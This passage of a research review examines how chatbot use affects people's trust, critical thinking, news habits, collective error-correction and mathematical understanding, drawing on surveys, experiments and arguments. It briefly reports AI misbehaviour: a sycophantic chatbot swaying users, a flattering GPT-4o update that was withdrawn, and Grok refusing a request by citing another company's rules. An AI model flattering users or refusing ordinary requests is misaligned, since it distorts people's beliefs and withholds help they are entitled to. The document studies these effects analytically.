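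If people now use these words without AI's help, Kobak and colleagues' 13.5% estimate isn't strictly a minimum, because some of the excess use came from writers who hadn't used AI. Word counts are also becoming less reliable as a measure of AI use. Geng and Trotta (2025) report in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that "delve" became less common in scientific abstracts soon after people began pointing it out in early 2024, while less conspicuous words typical of AI writing, such as "significant", kept becoming more common.

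Using words picked up from AI models is weak evidence that a person has also adopted the models' standards of reasoning. People often pick up words from colleagues and television without adopting their views on what counts as proof. A biologist may start writing "delve" and remain as strict about control groups as she ever was, or she may accept whatever a chatbot tells her without ever using the word. The spread of vocabulary does show that AI models can influence a very large number of people within two years. To find out whether reasoning spreads the same way, researchers would have to compare arguments, for example by counting how often writers give evidence, consider an objection or admit that they are unsure.

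### What scientists study

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics, and there was 22% less engagement between scientists' papers.

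This pattern resembles that of the short stories, which were individually better but more alike, though the cause is probably different. Most of these papers used AI to analyse data, and many predate chatbots. These methods need large datasets, so they draw scientists towards questions for which data already exist. The study also can't show how much AI itself raised scientists' output, because ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories may have adopted it first.

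Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found that researchers posted considerably more papers after their abstracts began to show signs of AI writing. These researchers also cited a more varied literature, including more books and recent work. But polished writing stopped being a good sign of quality, so readers who relied on it to decide which papers to trust now need another method.

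*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for several AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. An AI model may well catch mistakes that a tired reviewer would miss, but reviewers who all consult the same model may share its errors.

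### AI text on the web and in training data

Estimates of how much new web text is AI-written depend on how much AI text a page must contain to count. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles and classed about half of those from late 2024 as mainly AI-written, a share that had stopped rising. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, examined 900,000 pages that were new in April 2025. It found some AI text on 74% of them, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, and both estimates are more than a year old. They also count pages regardless of how many people read them, and Graphite found that AI-written articles were much rarer in Google's search results than on the web as a whole.

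Outsiders can't tell how much AI-written text from the web ends up in training data. Han and colleagues note that the last leading AI models with openly documented training data were trained partly on Stack Overflow and its sister sites. Companies have since disclosed less about their training data, although OpenAI signed an agreement in 2024 to use Stack Overflow's content. AI developers also train on AI-written text on purpose. Microsoft reported that text from other AI models made up 40% of the training mix for Phi-4, a small model it released in 2024. Developers can check and filter text they commission more easily than AI-written text they collect from the web by accident.

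No published study has traced an idea from an AI model's output into public writing and back into a later model. A case from December 2023 comes close. xAI's chatbot Grok refused a request by citing OpenAI's rules, and Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that Grok had picked some of it up in training. Text from one AI model had reached another through public writing, but it was a stock phrase that could spread without anyone believing it.

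The other case is the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy". In 2025 Aaron Snoswell and colleagues traced it to two papers from the 1950s, which a scanning error had garbled by joining words from neighbouring columns. A mistranslation from Farsi later put the same phrase into several Iranian papers. The researchers found that GPT-3 and some later AI models produced it, while older models did not. By then it had appeared in about two dozen papers. An AI model can learn an error from public text and reproduce it for new authors. But this error began with people, and some of those authors may have got the phrase from a translation.

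To fully trace how chatbot output spreads, researchers would have to identify a distinctive claim that a chatbot was the first to make, find people repeating it in public, and show that a later AI model learned it from them. Outsiders could do the first two steps, but the last would require access to a company's training data.

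## Surveys of users

Forum posts and page views show where people go for answers, but not how much they trust those answers or whether they check them. Researchers can use surveys to ask about this, and about habits built up over months, which they can't observe in a half-hour experiment. But surveys record only what people say about themselves.

### Low trust and growing use

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 1,036 American adults in summer 2026. Torres (2026) reports in *State of the Facts 2026* that 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable, while 49% were not very or not at all confident. Only 20% said it was easy to check whether AI-generated information is accurate.

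Even so, people are using AI more. In the press release for that survey, AP-NORC (2026) puts daily chatbot use at 11%, up from 6% in 2024. Polls with different questions give higher figures. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults who use AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about a quarter of adults use chatbots every day.

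Many people now see AI answers they didn't ask for. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of adults see such summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. Among those who have seen them, 58% trust them at least some, according to Plainspoke (2026), a newsletter relaying Pew's figures. AP-NORC's figure of 9% looks much lower, but it leaves out the roughly 42% of respondents who fell between the confident and the doubtful. Including them brings the total to about half, so both polls suggest that lukewarm trust is common.

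Lukewarm trust would be reasonable if people checked the answers that mattered. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) reports that about 70% of adults use search engines for news at least occasionally, often to find out whether a story is true. But a search page may now open with an AI summary, so someone who searches to check a chatbot's answer may just read a second AI answer. People who say they distrust AI may also still be influenced by it. In the warning-label experiment, the labels lowered people's opinion of a sycophantic chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them.

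### News and elections

*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of American adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never do. Among people who use chatbots for news at all, 57% say they come across apparent errors at least sometimes, and only 29% say it is easy to tell what is true. The 57% figure reflects only errors that users noticed, though Plainspoke takes it as a sign that users don't trust chatbots blindly.

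Before the 2026 midterm elections, Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that 8% of adults were using chatbots to get information about the elections. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for.

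The 8% in Pew's survey mostly wanted facts about candidates. *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* (Lee, 2026) reports Pew's finding that 71% of them had asked whether something they had heard or read elsewhere was accurate, while 40% had wanted suggestions on how to decide their vote. Checking a rumour is a good habit, but its value depends on how good the chatbot's answers are. The same article describes an audit by the nonprofit States United, which found no factual errors in ChatGPT's election answers in 2026. But ChatGPT left out the list of candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, an omission that a voter watching for false statements could easily miss.

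### When workers say they think critically

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how users check AI output. In the survey, 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly described 936 real tasks they had used it for. They said they had thought critically in 59% of these tasks, and by thinking critically they mostly meant making sure that the result was good enough.

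In their written answers, 114 workers described comparing AI output with outside sources, and 23 described checking the sources that the AI cited. One nurse compared a leaflet for diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines. Others explained why they hadn't checked: 83 relied on the AI to do the task well, 58 had trouble judging its output, and 44 lacked time. A sales representative with a daily quota said that missing it could mean losing the job, which left little time to think about the results.

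Workers were less likely to report thinking critically when they were more confident that the AI could do the task, and more likely when they were more confident that they could do it without AI. On a five-point scale, each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking, and each extra point of self-confidence with odds about 30% higher. For a worker who would otherwise report thinking critically on 60% of such tasks, one more point of confidence in the AI corresponds to about 43%, and one more point of self-confidence to 66%.

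This agrees with Shaw and Nave's experiments, in which people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. But Lee and colleagues didn't record whether the AI's output was correct. A worker who lets a chatbot fix her commas without checking the result may have learned from experience that it does this well. Shaw and Nave could identify misplaced trust because they had planted the errors.

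The surveys and experiments also had similar findings about stakes. Microsoft Research, where most of the survey's researchers work, says that people may review AI output less critically when a task seems unimportant and more thoroughly when it matters. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong answers about twice as often when they received pay and feedback. Lee and colleagues warn that people who save critical thinking for important tasks may be unready for them because they haven't practised on small ones, though their survey didn't test this.

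Workers also reported that thinking took less effort with AI in 79% of the cases that involved understanding and organising information, and in 55% of those that involved evaluating it. Lee and colleagues point out that workers might be doing the same thinking with more support, handing it to the AI, doing less of it, or mistaking an easier job for easier thinking. Reports of less effort are therefore poor evidence that workers think less critically.

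### Students who use AI routinely

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities about their habits across all their coursework. It measured reflection (noticing gaps in one's own understanding), need for understanding (wanting to know why a method works) and critical thinking (being open to other views and sceptical about evidence).

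Students whose routine use of AI was one standard deviation higher scored, on average, 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on need for understanding. Students who trusted AI more also used it more, and this higher use accounted for most of the link between trust and lower scores.

Some errors in the paper make its exact figures less reliable. The 95% confidence interval printed for need for understanding runs from 0.09 to 0.34, but the estimate is −0.21, so the interval is probably missing its minus signs. The interval for the indirect link between trust and reflection, −0.54 to −0.45, doesn't include the paper's estimate of −0.39.

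Choudhuri and colleagues describe students who enjoy technology, tolerate risk and feel confident with computers as especially prone to disengaging. These students used AI more, and heavier users reported weaker habits, but this doesn't show that the same amount of use harms them more than it harms others. The pattern was the same for students with more AI experience or more years at university, which is a reason to doubt that students grow out of it.

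The result for confident students does not necessarily contradict the survey of workers, where self-confidence went with more critical thinking. The workers rated their ability to do a task without AI, while the students rated their ability with computers. A person who knows accounting is well placed to spot a chatbot's mistake in a set of accounts, whereas being good with software may only make it easier to hand the accounts over to the chatbot.

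Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, studied a broader group of 666 people through surveys and interviews. People who used AI tools more often showed weaker critical thinking, largely because they offloaded more mental work, and the pattern was stronger among younger people (Dolan, 2025, *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading*). The journal issued a correction to the paper in September 2025. The main objection to treating these results as evidence of harm is that weak critical thinkers may offload more in the first place. This objection also applies to the survey of students.

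### Why the correlations are hard to interpret

People who dislike mental effort may use AI because it saves them effort. A student who hated working through proofs before ChatGPT existed may now paste them into it. She would score low on reflection and high on AI use even if AI had not changed her.

Showing that offloading links AI use to weaker thinking doesn't settle the direction. Suppose AI use leads to offloading, and offloading leads to weaker thinking. In a simple chain like this, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations along the way:

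$$r_{\text{use, thinking}} = r_{\text{use, offloading}} \times r_{\text{offloading, thinking}}$$

If AI use weakens critical thinking only by leading people to offload more of their thinking, the correlation between AI use and critical thinking equals the correlation between AI use and offloading multiplied by the correlation between offloading and critical thinking. If those two correlations are 0.6 and −0.6, for example, the first is −0.36. The same three correlations would appear if weak thinkers offloaded more and therefore used more AI, so a survey that measures everything at once can't distinguish the two explanations.

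People also misjudge their own thinking. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a study in which students who relied on AI-written notes found comprehension tasks easier but remembered less than students who wrote their own. If a survey had asked only how well they understood the material, AI notes might have looked helpful. Someone who has often read that AI makes people lazy may instead rate her thinking too low because she uses it. Lee and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by asking about actions, such as comparing an answer with a manual, which people can report more easily than the quality of their thoughts.

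Finally, a single survey can't show change. A student who scores 2 out of 5 for reflection may have dropped from 4 or always scored 2. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that heavy AI use weakens students' habits, which makes them depend on AI even more. They call this a cognitive debt cycle, but they acknowledge that their data show associations, not causes.

Repeating a survey with new people helps a little in detecting whether opinions have changed. Among adults who had seen AI summaries, the share who trusted them rose from 53% to 58% in Pew's surveys, while the share of all adults who had seen them rose from about 74% to 83%. If everyone who had already seen them in 2025 had kept the same opinion, nearly all of those who first saw them later would have to trust them to produce that increase. More likely, some people changed their minds, but the figures don't show who did, or whether the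 summaries had become more accurate.

### Following the same people

A panel study asks the same people the same questions at intervals, so it can compare each person with her earlier self. Suppose that how often person $i$ checks claims in year $t$ depends on a stable disposition $a_i$ and on how much she uses AI:

$$\text{checking}_{it} = a_i + b \times \text{use}_{it} + \text{other influences}_{it}$$

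Subtracting the first year from the second removes $a_i$, leaving only the changes in checking, AI use and other factors. A lifelong dislike of effort therefore no longer distorts the estimate of $b$. A new job with tight deadlines still could, because it might make someone use AI more and check less. More frequent surveys would help by showing whether checking fell before or after AI use rose.

Ibrahim and colleagues followed the same people for three weeks and found that users of a sycophantic AI did not become more certain over time, but three weeks is a short time for a habit to form. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, which covers a longer period, found the biggest increases in use among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over, and slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care. These findings don't show whether people check medical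 advice less than before.

Pollsters already have much of what they need for a longer study. Everyone in the election survey that Van Green describes belongs to Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing group that Pew can survey again. Each year, Pew could ask the same members how they use AI and how they decide what to believe. It could also show them a doubtful claim and record whether they look for its source, so the results wouldn't depend entirely on self-reports.

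## Arguments about a truth-seeking culture in the long run

Even a long panel study would cover only a few years, so claims about what AI will do to a society over a generation rest mostly on arguments. Many of these arguments depend on untested premises.

If the people of a town got all their beliefs from an oracle that had never been wrong, they would hold more true beliefs than any real population does. But they would have no way to notice if the oracle began to make mistakes, and they wouldn't know how to find anything out without it. The town would have no truth-seeking culture, meaning one that rewards people for correcting mistakes, keeps independent ways of checking claims, tolerates dissent and teaches the next generation to do the same. Pessimists think AI is making real societies more like this town. Some optimists disagree, and others think living in such a town wouldn't be so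 bad.

### Whether a decline could prevent its own repair

A society that is getting worse at reasoning may also be getting worse at noticing it. Yang and colleagues build on this idea, in roughly these steps:

1. AI can weaken people's collective ability to form accurate beliefs, through persuasion, cognitive offloading and feedback loops.
2. These three mechanisms probably strengthen one another.
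3. People need that same ability to notice the damage and repair it.
4. So it may be critical to act before the ability has eroded.

If people could repair the damage as easily late as early, there would be less reason to hurry. The argument therefore depends on the claim that repair requires the ability that is declining. To see what follows if it does, let $x$ be a society's ability to catch its own errors, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose AI wears away a fixed amount $d$ each year, while people rebuild the ability by teaching and correcting one another. They rebuild slowly when $x$ is near 0, because few people are left to teach, and when it is near 1, because there is little left to improve:

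$$\text{yearly change in } x = r\,x(1-x) - d$$

With $r = 0.4$ and $d = 0.05$, a society that starts above about 0.15 ends up near 0.85, while one that starts lower loses the ability altogether. If $d$ is above 0.1, every society loses it. But if people also regain the ability at a rate of 0.05 a year in some way that doesn't depend on $x$, such as by copying a neighbouring country that reasons better, no society slides to zero at $d = 0.05$. The numbers are invented, but they show that a decline perpetuates itself only where outside help is weaker than the damage.

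Individuals sometimes fail to notice what has gone wrong. Claude users who seemed to have adopted a false belief, for example, still rated those conversations better than average. Whole societies are more likely to notice, because some errors become obvious however badly people reason, as when a bridge collapses or a company runs out of money, and because not every group declines at once. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but that change was sudden. A gradual decline in how carefully people read would be much harder to spot.

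*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutions can fail even if nobody reasons any worse. Government agencies that invite public comments tend to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that someone cared enough to write it. Now that AI can write such letters in seconds, an agency can misjudge public opinion even if every letter comes from a real citizen and contains nothing false. The researchers add that the institutions weakened in this way are the ones that would have to regulate AI. This failure looks repairable, since an agency could survey a random sample of citizens instead of counting letters, but somebody has to notice the problem and pay for the survey.

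### Beliefs that people take from AI and keep

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) is about people who let an AI model form their beliefs for them. The paper sets three conditions for belief offloading. The AI's answer must be part of why the person came to hold the belief, the person must reason from the belief or act on it, and they must keep doing so later and in other situations.

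In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, a supermarket with a posh reputation. She keeps shopping there, and in time she and others come to see her as a posh sort of person, although her own values might have led her to the cheaper Aldi. They would consider it ordinary cognitive offloading if she had asked for a nearby shop with good prices and quality products, presumably because she would have set the standard herself. Changing one belief can also affect others connected to it, so a change to a central belief may affect many others.

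Guingrich and colleagues say that belief offloading differs from one-off reliance because it lasts. They also distinguish it from testimony, because a witness passes on a belief that somebody holds, while an AI model puts together a claim that the user wouldn't have reached alone. This distinction is weak, because teachers and newspaper columnists also combine and frame ideas in ways their audience wouldn't have thought of. The paper is also inconsistent about its three conditions, first requiring all of them and then saying that the first two may be enough.

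The conditions apply regardless of whether the belief is true or the trust is reasonable. Someone who gave up a conspiracy theory after talking to a chatbot, and acted on her new view for months, would meet all three conditions and probably be better off.

A pessimistic conclusion also depends on people being unable to tell when to drop a belief they got from AI. There is some evidence for this, since telling people in an experiment that their writing assistant had been biased did not reduce the shift in their opinions. But people may find it just as hard to discard what they picked up from a biased human colleague, and the experiment didn't compare the two. The clearer difference between AI and a colleague is scale. As Guingrich and colleagues point out, most users rely on a handful of AI models, so an update to one of them could move the beliefs of millions of people in the same direction.

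### Reliable answers without understanding

Someone can be justified in believing a claim because it came from a reliable source, or because she understands why it is true. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that a society needs both kinds of justification and that AI supplies only the first. If reliable answers are easy to get, people have less reason to learn why they are true. Professionals and citizens then become less able to do what others depend on them for. A doctor, for example, may be less able to recognise when a standard treatment doesn't suit a patient.

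Hila limits people's duty to apply these standards to the areas in which they are competent. A doctor should understand how a drug works, for example, but her patient needn't. Where people can't follow the reasons, Hila says they should consistently assess how reliable their sources are.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the stronger claim that AI models produce plausible wording without evaluating anything. It uses "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausibility replaces evaluation and people feel they know something they haven't judged. Hila similarly says that AI models pass on information that was justified elsewhere. Neither description fits mathematics in late 2026, where AI models find new proofs that software can check. But Hila's main worry doesn't depend on that description, because a sound proof doesn't improve anyone's understanding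 if nobody reads it.

The argument's weak point is its premise that people will stop trying to understand once they have reliable answers. In the classroom experiments, AI harmed or helped learning depending on how students used it. How people use AI seems to matter at least as much as how reliable it is.

One reply to these arguments is that people should defer to a source more accurate than they are. A user who can't tell which of a chatbot's answers are wrong will usually make more mistakes by overriding it. This is hard to dispute for a single question. If everyone in a society followed this advice, whether they would still catch errors would depend on how many exceptions the advice has.

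Suppose 10,000 people receive the same wrong answer, and each independently has a probability $q$ of checking it and reporting the mistake publicly. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1-(1-q)^{10{,}000}$$

If one person in 1,000 checks, somebody is almost certain to report the mistake, but if only one in 100,000 does, the chance falls to about 10%. So a society can manage with very few checkers, but it could lose its protection while hardly anyone's behaviour seemed to change, because the share of people who don't check would rise only from 99.9% to 99.999%. The calculation also assumes that a correction reaches everyone else, as it could on a public forum but doesn't in a private chat.

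Deference also requires people to judge which sources are reliable, and Maynard doubts that they can do this well with AI. People often judge speakers by how fluent, helpful and disinterested they seem. A person usually needs knowledge to speak fluently about a hard subject, and has to make an effort to be helpful. An AI model is fluent and helpful whether or not it is right, so users can infer little about its accuracy from these qualities, even though the model isn't faking them. Maynard accepts that people might learn better cues, as they learned to distrust advertising. Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable, but Shaw and Nave's experiments suggest the opposite, since participants who scored higher on an intelligence test followed wrong answers less often.

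### Older tools and cheaper checking

People have given up treasured skills before and kept learning about the world. Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, recalls finding useful books by chance in the library, next to the one he wanted. Online search largely ended this kind of discovery, but research continued. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind gives the example of longitude, which was once a great scientific challenge to work out. Satellite navigation now gives anyone their position, and nobody mourns the change.

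Cases such as satellite navigation show that people can lose a skill without giving up inquiry, but AI may not be similar enough for the comparison to hold. A sailor with a faulty satellite receiver soon finds that the harbour isn't where it should be, whereas someone who gets bad advice from an AI about a quarrel may never discover the mistake. Satellite navigation also depends on a small number of specialists who still understand clocks and orbits. Somebody has to keep training such specialists, and there is less reason to do so if AI can do their work too.

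AI could also improve on older tools by making claims easy to check. A reader commenting on a post by the research organisation Forethought argues that most of the work of collective reasoning is tracing a claim to its origin, working out what evidence it depends on and collecting the best arguments on each side. Almost everything people know about distant events has been relayed by many others, and few people have time to trace it to its source. AI can do much of this clerical work, and AI fact-checkers already agree closely with professionals on many claims.

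But making claims easier to check helps only if difficulty was what stopped people from checking. Shaw and Nave's participants could have checked the chatbot's answers with a few seconds of addition, and many didn't. The same commenter thinks motivation may be most of the problem. People who feel threatened, or who can't tell real evidence from fake, may fall back on believing what their own side believes. On this view, large numbers of convincing fakes can do harm without fooling anyone, because people correctly conclude that they can't tell what is true and stop trying. Another commenter expects the best AI to remain expensive, in which case careful checking would become easier mainly for people who can already afford advice.

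### Mathematics when the proofs are correct

In mathematics, people can know that a proof is valid without understanding it, because software can check it. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a four-page note announcing that, working with Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He published the full proof the same day as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which software checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

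When a computer checks a proof, people still have to confirm that the code states the right theorem, but that takes far less reading than checking the proof. Anyone can then rerun the check, and a student can use it to show that a professor is wrong. Correction, independent checking and dissent are therefore more secure in mathematics than in almost any other field. It is less certain that mathematicians will keep passing on their skills.

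In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems but say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. After someone solves a famous problem, mathematicians normally discuss and simplify the solution until students can learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies release solutions too quickly to leave time for this, and that mathematicians will stop passing ideas on to one another. They also note that supervisors often give students a problem mainly to develop the students' skills.

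In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) explains how progress on one of these goals could stop bringing progress on the others. He divides the work into five stages, in which mathematicians find a proof, verify it, explain it, absorb it into their own work and make it part of the standard theory. In the past, progress on one goal usually meant progress on the others, so counting solved problems was a reasonable way to measure all of them. AI speeds up finding and verifying proofs far more than it speeds up absorbing them. A public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already contains dozens of AI-written proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for.

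Better AI writing might not solve this. Tao expects AI models to get better at explaining proofs, but thinks a text can be too polished to learn from. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apology or an unusually careful step, so readers know where to slow down. As a young man, Tao wrote frustrated notes on a difficult 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, and he says struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought.

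Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees that there is a crisis but declined to sign the declaration. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he objects that many good mathematicians, including him, care most about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that end. He describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He took the differences between successive cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125), then the differences between those, and after a third round reached a constant, 6. He found that other powers also end in a constant. This got him no closer to a proof, but it helped him understand the subject much better when he met it in class years later.

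His story supports the claim that people learn from working on problems, but it weakens the case for keeping problems unsolved. Gowers learned from working on the case of cubes because he didn't know that Euler had settled it more than 200 years earlier. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore the subject, not the supply of open problems. A student can still work through a problem that AI has solved if she has a reason to.

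Professionals work on problems in large part for credit. A doctoral student may spend years on a problem partly because solving it could get her a job, and she has less reason to begin if an AI company may solve it first. The medallists say rushed announcements also leave no time to cite relevant earlier work, so mathematicians whose ideas an AI model used may go uncredited too. In Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan points out that universities had long rewarded people for producing papers, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at it.

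Several mathematicians therefore propose changing what earns credit. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes rewarding explanations of why an idea is natural, much as universities have rewarded new proofs. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) would judge and train people more by talks, discussion and oral examinations. These would show whether someone understands a proof, but they take far more of senior mathematicians' time than counting papers, and examiners may favour confident speakers. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals to require detailed accounts of how authors used AI. This would take less time, but readers would have to trust the authors.

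Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how Caltech students planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems, with a million dollars in computing credits from Anthropic and a matching sum from OpenAI. Thousands of people signed a letter against it, partly because they feared that AI companies would take credit for the students' work. After talks with the opponents, the organisers changed the goal to finding new proofs of old results and gave some teams two months to write up their work with mentors. Both companies dropped out. One of the candidate results has a proof that fills an entire 1963 issue of a journal, so a shorter proof would be a real contribution to understanding.

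Nobody has yet measured whether mathematicians understand less than they did. Proofs and Prompts reports that more than 7,200 people signed the medallists' declaration within five days, which shows that the worry is widely shared but not that it is justified. Nguyen replies that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that some human proofs run to thousands of pages. That is true, but somebody could explain each part of those proofs. A loss of understanding would do more harm in medicine or law than in mathematics, because no software can certify a diagnosis or a verdict, and people's understanding is one of the main ways they catch mistakes.

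### Proposals for AI conduct and institutions

Several proposals aim to keep people checking AI answers without making those answers worse. They are less drastic than the remedy in the knowledge-collapse model, which is to limit the precision of AI advice.

A chatbot could show a source and a confidence level for each claim. The commenter at Forethought wants AI to trace claims to their sources. Maynard argues that people's trust should match the reliability of what AI tells them, but acknowledges that achieving this might mean giving up some of the fluency and helpfulness that users value. Sources help only if people open them, and people click on fewer search results when Google shows an AI summary. A visible confidence level may be more useful because reading it takes no extra effort, but developers would have to make sure it was well calibrated.

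The same commenter would have AI collect the best arguments for and against a claim. Conlon and Schwardmann's decision tasks suggest that including opposing points can help. But *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* warns that arguments may become worse evidence as AI gets better at making them. Suppose there is a compelling argument for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. By Bayes' rule, hearing a compelling argument for a claim triples the odds that it is true. If AI can write a compelling argument for any claim, hearing one doesn't change the odds.

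That problem would arise only if AI became extremely persuasive without becoming equally truthful, which the paper describes as plausible. A chatbot could reduce the problem by giving opposing facts that users can check, instead of a polished argument for each side. Balanced answers have other drawbacks. They are longer, they can make a settled question look open, and users tend to see a chatbot that challenges them as biased.

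Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that governments buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on one AI model. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes the danger as a "monoculture" in which everyone gathers information, frames problems and weighs evidence in the same way. Using several models means paying for several systems and sometimes using one that isn't the best available. The benefit depends on how different their mistakes are. If two models are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, both are wrong on one question in 400. If they share half their errors, both are wrong on at least one in 40. Buyers would need to test for shared errors, since models from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

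The case for outside audits is that changes in AI conduct are hard to judge without knowing how they affect people. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that developers' usual tests of individual AI models miss effects that appear only when millions of people or whole institutions use the models. They propose simulating those effects in advance and keeping records of how AI contributed to official decisions. Hila goes further, proposing that organisations or legislatures impose some duties on how people use AI. Organisations would have to spend time enforcing these duties, and a badly written rule could reduce checking to a formality.

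An audit of how AI models affect users would need comparison groups, months of follow-up and access to companies' data. Testing models for sycophancy before release, as Cheng and colleagues propose, would be quicker, but it would measure the models' answers rather than their effects on users. Conversation records also contain some of the most private things people write, so auditors would need users' consent or a secure way to work without seeing individual chats. Because companies release new models every few months, a six-month audit would either delay a release or report on a model that many users had already stopped using.
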